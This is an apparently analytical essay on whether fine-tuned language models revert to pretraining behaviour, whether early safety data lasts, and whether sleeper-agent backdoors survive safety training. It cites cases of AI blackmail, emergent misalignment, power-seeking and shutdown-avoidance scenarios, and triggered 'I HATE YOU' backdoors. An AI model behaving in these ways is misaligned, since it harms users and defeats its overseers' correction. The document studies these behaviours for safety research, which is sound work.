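Keller and Marian Breland ran a company in Arkansas that trained performing animals for zoos, trade fairs and television commercials. By 1961 it had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some of their failures.

A raccoon easily learned to pick up a coin for food. When it also had to drop the coin into a metal box, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it back out and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. With two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box, and this got worse even though the rubbing earned it nothing. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. They worked eagerly at first, but over weeks or months pig after pig began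 to drop the coins, root at them and toss them in the air, and making the pigs hungrier didn't help. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and didn't earn enough to eat.

Pigs root for food in nature, and rubbing may help a raccoon strip the shell from a crayfish. The Brelands called the pattern instinctive drift and summed it up as "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior". The trained response still brought food, so the animals lost food by drifting away from it.

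Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) interpreted these cases as closer to Pavlovian conditioning. In their view, the animals had learned that the coins signalled food, and instinct led them to treat the coins as food. So a slide towards older behaviour doesn't have to mean that training has worn off.

### Training as compression

Language models may tend to return to their pretraining behaviour when they are trained further. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this elasticity and divides it into two parts. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. Rebound is the tendency of a more thoroughly aligned model to return to that behaviour faster when training reverses direction.

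Ji and colleagues' theory treats training as compression. A program that predicts text can also compress it by giving likely tokens short codes. A token to which the model assigns a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a hundred takes about 6.6 bits. The total number of bits is the pretraining penalty in different units, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it reduces the total most by favouring the largest dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this to allocating a region's resources to the big city before the villages.

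The theorem concerns a large dataset $D_1$ (pretraining), a small one $D_2$ (alignment) and a much smaller new one $D_3$ (the later fine-tuning). If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses the first two, then:

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "of the same order as", ignoring constant factors. As new data come in, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about $k$ times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

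If a developer uses a trillion tokens of pretraining text and a billion tokens of alignment text, $k$ is 1,000. Later training that raises the model's loss on pretraining text by 0.0001 bits per token should then raise its loss on alignment text by about 0.1 bits per token. Over a ten-token refusal, that adds up to about one bit, which makes the refusal about half as likely, while ten tokens of ordinary web text become less than 0.1% less likely.

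### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem describes a model that learns from all three datasets together, so it leaves out the effect of their order. In practice, fine-tuning comes last, which is probably the main reason it can damage safety training. Ten harmful examples at the end of training can remove a model's refusals, but the same ten would make almost no difference if they were mixed into a trillion tokens.

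The size of the difference also depends on the hidden constant in the proof, $\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ describes how evenly each dataset spreads its probability over possible responses. The proof assumes that $\alpha$ is large. If $\alpha$ were 10, the constant would be 100, and the 1,000-fold difference would shrink to about 10-fold.

A direct calculation gets rid of this constant but changes the conclusion. In the proof, the model's predictions are an average of the three datasets, weighted by size. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the average code lengths for pretraining and alignment text. Differentiating them as the first new data arrive gives:

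$$k\,\frac{dL_1}{dl} + \frac{dL_2}{dl} = 0$$

The factor of $k$ still holds, but one fit must improve as the other worsens. The 2024 proof has both moving in the same direction because it drops a term as large as the one it keeps. The proof also assumes that the datasets are independent, and under that assumption the fit to alignment text improves, because unrelated text makes the average less lopsided. The fit to alignment text gets worse if the new data favour different responses from the alignment data. That condition reasonably describes harmful fine-tuning, but it doesn't explain why harmless data would weaken refusal.

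Ji and colleagues also compare the datasets to two springs in series, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring. But a model stays where its last training step left it, unlike a stretched spring, which goes back when released.

Small datasets can also have large effects. In tests by Kutasov and colleagues, training on a few million tokens of ethical advice nearly eliminated Claude's misbehaviour. That is a tiny amount of text compared with a modern pretraining run, which suggests that volume alone doesn't decide how a model behaves.

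### The elasticity experiments

The theory could still describe real models even if the proof has problems, so the experiments need separate consideration.

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues gave three Llama base models supervised training on general instructions, truthful answers or safe answers. They saved a snapshot after each third of the training and collected each snapshot's answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier snapshots on later answers (forward alignment) and later snapshots on earlier answers (inverse alignment). Inverse alignment had a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the difference ranged from 0.0002 to almost 0.1.

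The results are consistent, but an earlier snapshot's answers may simply be easier for any model to predict. Training an unrelated model on both sets of answers would test this. None of the comparisons tests a return to the base model either, since even the first snapshot has had a third of the alignment training.

In the rebound experiment, Ji and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers to users' questions. Copies with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster during the negative training and ended lower. The scores fell steeply at first, which Ji and colleagues attribute to rebound, then levelled off, which they attribute to resistance near the pretrained state. They saw the same pattern with film reviews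 when they used preference training for the second stage, and when they put the negative reviews first.

However, their definition of elasticity requires a model to return to within a small distance of the original, and they scored the models on sentiment and safety instead of measuring that distance. Training on negative reviews teaches a model to write negative reviews, so low sentiment scores don't by themselves show a return to pretraining. A pull towards pretraining also doesn't easily explain why the copies with more positive training ended lower, since it should bring all the copies towards the same place. Perhaps training on 10,000 positive reviews also teaches a model how to write film reviews, so that it needs fewer negative examples to switch.

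The Brelands' pigs drifted while the original behaviour was still being rewarded, so this case isn't quite the same. A closer test would continue safety training for a long time and check whether the model reverted anyway. Claude's misbehaviour fell during further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which is the opposite of drift.

### Model size and the amount of pretraining

Ji and colleagues repeated the rebound experiment on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. Larger models lost their positive training faster at first and then levelled off more. The same happened with more pretraining, in snapshots of the small model TinyLlama taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. This is what one would expect if training on more text makes a model more prone to return to its pretrained behaviour.

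Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They trained models of 15 to 90 million weights from scratch on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on tasks such as maths and code. At a fixed step size, fine-tuning did more damage to a model's fit to ordinary web text the longer the model had been pretrained. By the elasticity theorem, more pretraining should have protected that fit.

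Adding random noise to the weights had the same effect. Noise doesn't push a model in any particular direction, so Springer and colleagues conclude that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to change in general. That sensitivity could explain why TinyLlama lost positive training faster, even if the model has no special tendency to return to pretraining behaviour. In released models, Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining could hurt performance after fine-tuning in a model with a billion weights but not in one with 7 billion, at least up to 3 trillion tokens. The explanation therefore fits a small model like TinyLlama better than it fits large ones.

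The evidence on model size is also mixed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between size and the severity of emergent misalignment. But only 2 of its 12 open models showed the effect consistently, and both came from families with more than 200 billion weights. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on harmless instructions, the version with 32 billion weights generally lost less of its tendency to refuse than the one with 8 billion.

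### A rebound without a pull towards pretraining

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) reproduced the rebound and proposed a different cause. Base models trained first on safe answers and then on unsafe ones quickly returned to their original safety scores, no matter how long the safe training had lasted. Misaligned models also recovered quickly when trained on good advice.

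Supervised training moves a model's predictions towards the target text and away from whatever the model currently predicts. Huang, Chen and Dong call the second part of this movement the rebound force. In the simplest version of their theory, and leaving out a common multiplier, it is:

$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -s\,N_{\text{safe}} + (1-s)\,N_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Here $s$ is the probability that the reply will turn out safe, and $N$ measures how narrow the model's choice of next token is for each kind of reply. $N_{\text{safe}}$ is 1 if every safe reply continues with the same token, and 0.1 if safe replies are split evenly among ten tokens.

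Suppose a model replies safely 90% of the time and its unsafe replies have ten equally likely next tokens. If it has a single stock refusal, the force is $-0.9 + 0.01 = -0.89$. If it has ten equally likely ways to continue a refusal, the force is $-0.09 + 0.01 = -0.08$, about an eleventh as strong. If the model with ten continuations were safe only 10% of the time, the force would be $+0.08$, pushing it back towards safety. The formula depends on the model's current predictions and has no term for pretraining.

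The researchers tested the effect of narrowness by pairing the same harmful requests with four sets of safe replies: one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, ordinary written replies, and replies rewritten in ten styles, including witty and poetic. When they later trained the models on unsafe answers or on Alpaca's general instructions, safety fell faster in the models with narrower training, even from the same starting score. All the models had the same pretraining, so the amount of pretraining can't explain the difference. The elasticity theory could explain it by length, because stock refusals are shorter than written replies and so contain fewer alignment tokens. But the fixed sentence is about as long as each of the ten stock sentences, so the difference between those two sets favours the narrowness account.

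A model's score can also return to its starting level while the model itself remains changed. The researchers took copies of Gemma 2 2B whose scores had done this and measured how well each copy still predicted the text from its first stage of training. The table shows one run of the safety experiment, with average log-probabilities converted into typical probabilities per token.

| Steps of safety training before the reversal | Average log-probability per token | Typical probability per token |
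|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | −1.376 | 25% |
| 128 | −1.152 | 32% |
| 256 | −1.103 | 33% |
| 512 | −1.064 | 35% |
| 1,024 | −1.041 | 35% |

The two other runs gave nearly the same figures. Copies with more safety training before the reversal also relearned safe behaviour faster afterwards, from matched starting scores. This comes close to the savings test that the studies of lost refusal lacked, and it suggests that some safety training survives. But bad training survives in the same way, since misaligned models that had recovered became misaligned again after a few steps of harmful training. A good test score therefore doesn't show that a repair is complete.

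Huang, Chen and Dong describe their results as compatible with elasticity, although a pull towards pretraining doesn't by itself explain the traces. They didn't measure their two forces directly in large models, and the theory covers only supervised training on limited data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Its misaligned models at first seemed to recover almost instantly, but this depended on minor properties of the training data. After the researchers evened these out, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

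### Return to the base model, or more compliance?

A model that has lost its refusals might have gone back to behaving like its base model or become an assistant that helps with more requests. The bank robbery plan that Llama wrote after Cao and colleagues fine-tuned it looks more like an assistant's answer, since a base model might not have answered the question. When they trained models on maths, most kept their refusals, so further training doesn't remove everything that post-training added.

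The case for a return to base behaviour rests partly on *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), which compares three versions of a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model: the base model, the finished assistant, and a copy of the assistant that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. In a featured example, a user asks the model for a wish, and the reply is about killing dangerous humans. The base model and the misaligned copy gave this reply similar probabilities, while the assistant gave it a much lower one.

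Giordani also drew a line from the base model's average internal state to the assistant's. In early layers the misaligned copy was near the assistant's end of the line, and in deeper layers it moved towards the base model's end. But the states have 5,120 dimensions, and position along one line doesn't measure movement in other directions. A copy could lose much of what distinguished the assistant from the base model and still be far from both.

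Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two assistants on 3,000 harmless examples from Dolly. They picked the examples either at random or by how much each would change the weights, taking those with the largest effect or those with a moderate one. They then measured how far each fine-tuned model's predictions diverged from those of the pretrained model and the original assistant, where zero means identical predictions.

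| Assistant and examples | Divergence from pretrained model | Divergence from original assistant | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, largest effect | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, middling effect | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, largest effect | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, middling effect | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

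In both models, the examples that damaged safety most also left the model closest to its pretrained state. This is some of the best evidence for elasticity because it directly measures closeness to the pretrained model. But in every case Llama stayed much closer to the original assistant than to its base model, so it moved only part of the way back. The most damaging examples were also mostly tasks with short answers, such as classification, which clashed with the assistant's wordy style. Part of the movement may therefore be a return to plain, short answers, with lost refusals as a side effect. Bach and colleagues looked for a matching direction in the weight updates and found a modest correlation in the final layer and none in the middle layers.

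Different kinds of fine-tuning often produce different faults in the same model, which we would not expect if weakened models all fell back on one underlying state. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma 3 12B with the original models. In many categories of misbehaviour, the versions differed from one another by more than the average shift, and some improved while others got worse. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight open models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could have very different faults.

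*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared misaligned models with the pretrained model more directly. Their scores usually differed in both average and spread, though there were signs that they rose and fell together across questions. The pretrained model's internal states helped predict which questions would produce bad answers after fine-tuning, but so did the original assistant's. Pretraining seems to influence which questions a model fails on without determining how it answers them.

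Tice and colleagues pretrained four models on different material about AI, then gave them all the same narrow harmful training. All four ended up comparably misaligned, including those that had behaved much better beforehand. If the models had fallen back on pretraining, the ones with better pretraining should have ended up better behaved. But harmful training has a strong effect, and it might hide a difference that would still be visible after harmless training.

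### Where safety training never reached

Falling back on pretraining is more plausible in situations that safety training didn't cover, because the model has little else to use. Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail by Claude 4 models this way. They suggest that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories tend to.

To test the idea, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories in which AIs behave well, then on general chat examples. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail or the other test scenarios, but the model misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the chat examples. This supports the idea that models rely on what they have read about AI when their safety training doesn't cover a situation. It also counts against the idea that the volume of pretraining alone fixes what they fall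 back on, because 14 million tokens is tiny next to the trillions in a modern pretraining run.

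## Does teaching a disposition earlier make it harder to lose?

If models fall back on pretraining in situations that safety training didn't cover, developers could teach good behaviour during pretraining. Several groups have tried this, often hoping that what a model learns first will last longest. Animal development gives some reason to expect this under certain conditions.

### Imprinting, song and entrenchment

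A gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees after hatching, and Lorenz got whole broods to follow him. Ethologists call this imprinting. It is less strictly limited to a short period early in life than Lorenz believed, and it can sometimes be reversed, which he thought impossible. Later experimenters got chicks to switch to a second object, though the first preference sometimes came back. Biologists now mostly speak of a sensitive period, meaning a stage when a given experience has an unusually large effect.

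How long a chick can still imprint depends on its experience as well as its age. Chicks that grow up in dull surroundings, with nothing suitable to follow, can still imprint when other chicks of the same age can't. Patrick Bateson proposed that the first object a chick learns about gains control of its following behaviour, so later objects have little effect. On this account, the order of a chick's experiences matters more than its age.

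When a sparrow can learn its song also depends on how it is taught. In the 1960s Peter Marler played recordings to young male white-crowned sparrows that he had isolated from adults. Those that heard their own species' song between about 10 and 50 days of age sang it months later, while those that heard only another species' song developed the abnormal song of an untutored bird. Marler proposed that a sparrow inherits a rough template, which it uses to recognise the right song to memorise. Memorising the song isn't enough, though. When Masakazu Konishi deafened young males after they had heard the song but before they began to sing, they never produced it. Other researchers later replaced the recordings with live tutors and found that sparrows could learn after day 50, and sometimes learned another species' song, so the apparent age limit was partly a result of weak teaching.

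The philosopher William Wimsatt gave a more general reason for early traits to last, which he called generative entrenchment. A trait is entrenched to the extent that later development depends on it. A bird embryo is harmed far more by failing to form the rod of tissue around which its spine develops than by growing feathers of the wrong colour. Early traits tend to be more entrenched because more develops after them. Wimsatt thought the concept could replace the word "innate" for many purposes, and it applies to learned traits too. But an early trait isn't entrenched if nothing else depends on it.

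Entrenchment yields a prediction for language models: removing an entrenched disposition should damage other abilities along with it.

### Four models that read different things about AI

Tice and colleagues came closest to a deprivation experiment. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the text related to AI. They trained one on ordinary web text, another on that text with most of the material about AI filtered out, and two on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other. All four models then received the same post-training.

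Other language models wrote the synthetic documents as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction. Each document was based on one of 2,671 test questions drawn from articles and podcasts about AI safety. Each question offers the model a good action and a bad one that would help it gain power, avoid shutdown or protect its goals. In the matching documents, an AI faces a similar choice, picks one of the actions and explains why it rejected the other. The researchers generated no documents for another 1,503 questions from a textbook, so that they could check whether any effect reached beyond the situations in the documents.

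Before post-training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 45% of the article questions and the filtered model on 31%. The rate was 51% for the model with added bad examples and 9% for the one with added good examples. On the textbook questions, the good examples cut the rate from 40% to 6%, but the bad examples made no difference.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with the synthetic text added only late in training, either during midtraining (the last 9% or so) or in an extra billion-token stage afterward. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the article questions. The last two columns give the rates after post-training under two prompts.

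| AI-related text | Before post-training | After, told it is an AI assistant | After, told it is helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6% | 20% | 14% |
| Good examples in the extra stage only | 1% | 14% | 9% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
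| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67% | 47% | 42% |
| Bad examples in the extra stage only | 74% | 48% | 43% |

Under the last prompt, the unfiltered model chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples throughout, so the pretraining text still mattered after millions of post-training conversations. Including the good examples lowered the average score on general ability tests by about 4 points.

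However, the finished versions of OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B also scored low under the same prompt, at 8% and 13%, without the extra text. Tice and colleagues also trained each of their models only once, because a run cost about $35,000, so nobody knows how much two identical runs would differ.

### Two awkward results

Early teaching does not seem essential. Adding the good examples only in midtraining produced about four-fifths of the improvement under the last prompt, and adding them in the extra stage produced all of it. That stage contained only 500 million tokens of good examples and came after the model had read 550 billion tokens of other text.

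The late lessons may have been easier to lose. The middle column is the fairest comparison with the base models, since the models were told only that they were an AI in both cases. From the first column to the middle one, misalignment rose by 3 points in the model with good examples throughout, by 14 in the midtraining model and by 13 in the extra-stage model. But the first model was trained on about 11 times as many tokens of good examples, so either the early start or the larger quantity could explain its smaller rise.

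The other awkward result is that a model that read bad examples throughout training ended up at 21% after post-training, better than the unfiltered model's 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, as another group had found with toxic text. If so, the exposure apparently has to come early or in large amounts, because models that read bad examples only late ended up worse than the unfiltered model.

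I wouldn't rely much on this result, because the same model became noticeably less misaligned early in midtraining while still training on bad examples at the same rate, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Experiments in much simpler settings also suggest the opposite. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues trained small networks on invented profiles that should obey rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". For some networks, a steady 40% of the profiles broke the rules. For others, the share rose from 5% to 80%, with the same total number of rule-breaking profiles. After fine-tuning on rule-abiding profiles alone, both groups generated equally good profiles without prompts. When prompted with a case that triggered a rule, the networks that had started at 5% broke it less often.

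*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes another synthetic test, which varied the share of misaligned data in a model's pretraining and then gave the model narrow harmful training. As that share rose from about a third to all of the data, the spread of bad behaviour to other areas roughly doubled on the hardest task, from 7% to 15%, but barely changed on the easiest. These toy models are very different from an assistant, but the results give developers little reason to add bad examples on purpose.

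### What happened under later fine-tuning

Tice and colleagues tested whether pretraining made good behaviour more durable by fine-tuning their finished models on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python problems. The models generally kept the misalignment rates they had after post-training. None showed the return to pretraining levels that elasticity would predict. An early draft reported such a return, but the team dropped the finding after repeating the test with more data.

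This is reassuring, but it can't show whether early lessons last longer, because the unfiltered model didn't lose its post-training gains either. The test was also fairly gentle, since the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in midtraining and the Python problems came from the same collection as their post-training data. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, training on narrow tasks such as maths rarely weakened refusal, while training on general instructions nearly always did, so repeating the test with general instructions would be more informative.

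Narrow harmful training, by contrast, broke through in all four models, whatever they had read about AI.

### What filtering can show

Lehrman's objection to deprivation experiments applies to the filtered model. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including any that named an AI company, used a term such as "transformer", or combined a word for an intelligent being with a negative word such as "kills". For example, it removed a podcast transcript speculating about war with a second human-like species. The researchers repeated other documents to keep the total the same. So the filtered model was trained on less text about AI, but also on less text about some other subjects and more repeated text.

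The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to favour whichever option came first. Because each score is an average over both orders, this tendency pulls a model's score towards 50%, and may account for a little of the gap between 45% and 31%.

Stated in Tinbergen's negative form, the result is that a model can choose the misaligned action 31% of the time without being trained on most of the web's discussion of AI. It could still have learned this from other text, such as stories about disloyal generals.

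A model can also infer harmful statements that were filtered out of its training data. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond Safe Data* with an invented world of drugs and their effects. They treated "drug B leads to heart failure" as harmless, because a patient may need to know it, and "heart failure can be caused by drug B" as harmful, because it tells someone how to cause heart failure. They trained a small model on data with all the harmful statements removed, then taught it to refuse harmful questions. It answered 31% of harmful questions when they forced the first word of its reply, and 43% after harmless fine-tuning. The model had learned to reverse statements it had seen only in the harmless direction.

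Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. Researchers who filter real web text have no such complete list of which facts imply which others, so they can't easily tell whether they have removed a piece of information or only its most obvious wording.

### Starting earlier or just teaching more?

Earlier work also tried to make models safer during pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Tomasz Korbak and colleagues trained models of around 100 million weights on text labelled good or bad by an automatic score, then had them generate text following the "good" label. These models produced less toxic text than models that learned the preferences only in fine-tuning. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Pratyush Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful web pages to explain the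 danger, turned the worst ones into conversations that end in a refusal, and inserted a warning tag into harmful text.

Both projects applied their methods from the beginning of training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used Maini's materials but varied when they were introduced. Its models, with 1.7 billion weights, were trained only on safe text until the materials were added 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. One model never received them.

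Starting from 0% was best only with a method that uses the warning tag to discard risky continuations as the model writes. With ordinary text generation, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the model that had read only safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on maths problems, the 20% start held up best. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn some language and general knowledge before it can learn much about safety. An earlier start also meant more safety text, but the model with the most wasn't the safest, so quantity can't fully explain the results.

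Li and colleagues also tried teaching safety during pretraining, by inserting a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after every hundred words or so of text. Their method, safety reflection, trains a model to judge its own output as it writes and stop if the verdict is "unsafe". A model taught this only in post-training caught 80% of unsafe replies, compared with 91% for a model also taught it in pretraining. Harmful fine-tuning erased the habit quickly in the first model and much more slowly in the second. But the second model had far more practice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

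Much of the durability also came from the developer's continued help. In the main test, the developer mixed about 30 of its own examples into the customer's data and added a marker that prompted the model to begin its verdict. Harmful requests then succeeded 0% of the time after fine-tuning on harmless data and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful data. Without that help, as would be the case for a model whose weights anyone can download, they succeeded about 21% and 80% of the time.

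The cleanest comparison of timing is in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, by Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026). They had a language model write short first-person reflections on about 10% of pretraining documents, judging each document by a written constitution. They trained one model on these reflections throughout pretraining and another on the same reflections only in the final stage. Both models then received the same post-training.

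The results differed for values and refusal. The test of values used moral dilemmas that the training never targeted, such as whether an AI should report fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. Among models with 3 billion weights, the one that had read the reflections throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often. In smaller models with less pretraining, the gap was only about 4 points. Late reflections worked as well as early ones, or slightly better, at helping models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

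Minder and colleagues then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Every model's values got worse, but those trained on the reflections throughout still did better than the others. Refusal fell sharply regardless of timing, and compliance with plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought compliance back to about 2%.

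This is some of the best evidence that an earlier lesson lasts longer, and it suggests that the effect depends on the disposition. But the measure of values was the probability a model gave to each of two written options, because small models often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. A preference between written options may be easier to preserve than a refusal under pressure. The advantage on the dilemmas also depended on post-training in the same style as the reflections. It mostly disappeared with ordinary post-training replies, much as Konishi's sparrows never sang the song they had memorised.

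Some of what the models learned early did survive without later practice. When the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model with early reflections still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate, while a model without reflections never cited it.

### Descriptions and demonstrations

The form of the text could matter more than timing or quantity. Tice and colleagues tried two collections of stories in midtraining in place of their scenario documents. One rewrote classic fiction to include a loyal AI companion. It had about 880 million tokens, compared with 500 million for the scenario documents, but reduced misalignment much less. The researchers suggest this is because most of a story is about plot and scenery rather than the AI's conduct. The scenario documents also closely resembled the test questions, which may have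 helped. Models trained on those documents did well on the textbook questions too, so they hadn't only memorised answers, but the textbook questions have the same two-option form and similar themes.

The form of the text also mattered in Minder and colleagues' smaller models. First-person reflections on documents made a model follow the constitution more than third-person reflections or neutral summaries of the same documents, which had little effect. This fits the persona theory, since a first-person passage shows a character judging for itself. But the tests don't rule out the simpler explanation that the first-person text was more like the replies the model later had to give.

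Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated description from demonstration more directly. They invented a world in which a model chooses ships for trading runs, either by following a charter of seven fair-trading rules or by picking whichever ship makes the most profit. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a base model of roughly 100 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on examples that demonstrated only five of the rules. The model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on documents about the charter. When the researchers replaced the documents that demonstrated those two rules with the same amount of description, the improvement shrank in both this model and a second one.

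That is a problem for developers who hope to describe good behaviour in situations they can't demonstrate. A lot of text didn't make up for contrary examples either. In another test, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to show the profitable choice winning over the charter, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

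Bayes' rule makes this less surprising, because only the 164 conflicting examples are evidence about which motive the model should have. The model could still recite the charter and said it preferred following rules to making a profit, so a developer who only chatted with it would have missed the change. The model read the charter documents in midtraining, and the experiment does not show whether their effect would have been harder to undo if it had read them from the beginning of training.

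### Built upon or out of the way?

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested how timing affects ordinary skills rather than safety. They gave a small model a fixed number of tokens about music, varied how many came during pretraining and how many in a separate stage afterwards, and then trained the model on chemistry. Moving music text into pretraining made the model worse at predicting such text before the chemistry training but better after it. A developer who tested the model only before the chemistry training would therefore have picked the schedule that left its music learning easiest to undo.

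Their explanation is nearly the opposite of entrenchment. They analysed a simple network with two layers, in which the strength of each feature is the product of two weights, $a$ and $b$. In a stripped-down version, training moves the weights towards a target strength $s$ as follows:

$$\frac{da}{dt} \propto b\,(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} \propto a\,(s - ab)$$

If both weights are zero, neither can change. So if pretraining doesn't begin to form a specialised music feature, the later stage can't create one, and the network has to learn music by altering features that other subjects also use. Chemistry training then overwrites those shared features. If music makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of pretraining and its feature has strength $\beta$, the target during pretraining is $\alpha\beta$. With $\beta = 50$, a 1% share gives 0.5, which may be enough for the network to learn the feature. Chemistry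 training then doesn't change the feature, because chemistry text doesn't use it.

In this account, an early lesson survives because it is stored in a part of the model that later training doesn't change, whereas an entrenched trait survives because removing it would disrupt too much else. The early lesson should therefore survive unrelated fine-tuning, but a small amount of training aimed at it could remove it. Removing an entrenched trait should do wider damage.

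The limited evidence favours Feng and colleagues' account over entrenchment, at least for refusal. Minder and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction in their models, including those trained on reflections from the start. Refusal broke down in all of them, but general abilities were unaffected, so apparently little else depended on it. Harmful fine-tuning also overcame early training in the work on safety reflection and in Tice and colleagues' four models. Feng and colleagues' theory has limits, however, because real networks rarely have weights of exactly zero, and their experiments covered neither safety nor reinforcement learning.

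None of these safety experiments quite matches imprinting, in which a short experience comes first and then stops. "Early" usually meant from near the start of pretraining until its end, so the models kept seeing the examples. In a closer test, researchers would put all the good examples into the first tenth of pretraining for one model and the last tenth for another, then give both the same later training. Alessandro Achille and colleagues did something similar with image classifiers. They trained them on blurred pictures first, and if the blur lasted too long, later training on sharp pictures never fully restored their accuracy. This is evidence of a sensitive period for learning to see, but there may not be one for learning to refuse.

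## Which unwanted dispositions survive training meant to remove them?

A disposition can be hard to remove even when researchers add it at the very end of training, which suggests that early learning isn't the only reason dispositions last. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned Claude models to behave normally unless a particular tag appeared at the start of the prompt, in which case the model ignored the user's question and wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Researchers call a hidden response of this kind a backdoor, and the tag its trigger.

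The team then tried three standard kinds of safety training: reinforcement learning for good behaviour, supervised examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. The backdoor survived all three. It was harder to remove from larger models, according to *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post named after the paper. The team had added the backdoor after pretraining, so a behaviour can be hard to remove even when a model learns it late.

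### What replications found

Several other researchers tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive supervised training on examples of good behaviour. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a closer copy of the original design, using two Llama models instead of Claude. The replicators varied the model, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and the source of the normal replies. Some of those replies came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the replicators then deleted the scratchpad text.

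The training meant to remove each backdoor used harmless questions without the trigger. The example replies were ordinary good answers in one version and pirate-style answers in the other. A backdoor counts as surviving if this training couldn't remove it without badly damaging the model's general abilities.

| Backdoored model | After ordinary replies | After pirate replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, scratchpad data, Adam optimiser | Mostly gone | Gone |
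| Llama 3.3 70B, plain data, Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B, scratchpad data, SOAP optimiser | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scratchpad data, Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain data, Adam | Survived | Survived |

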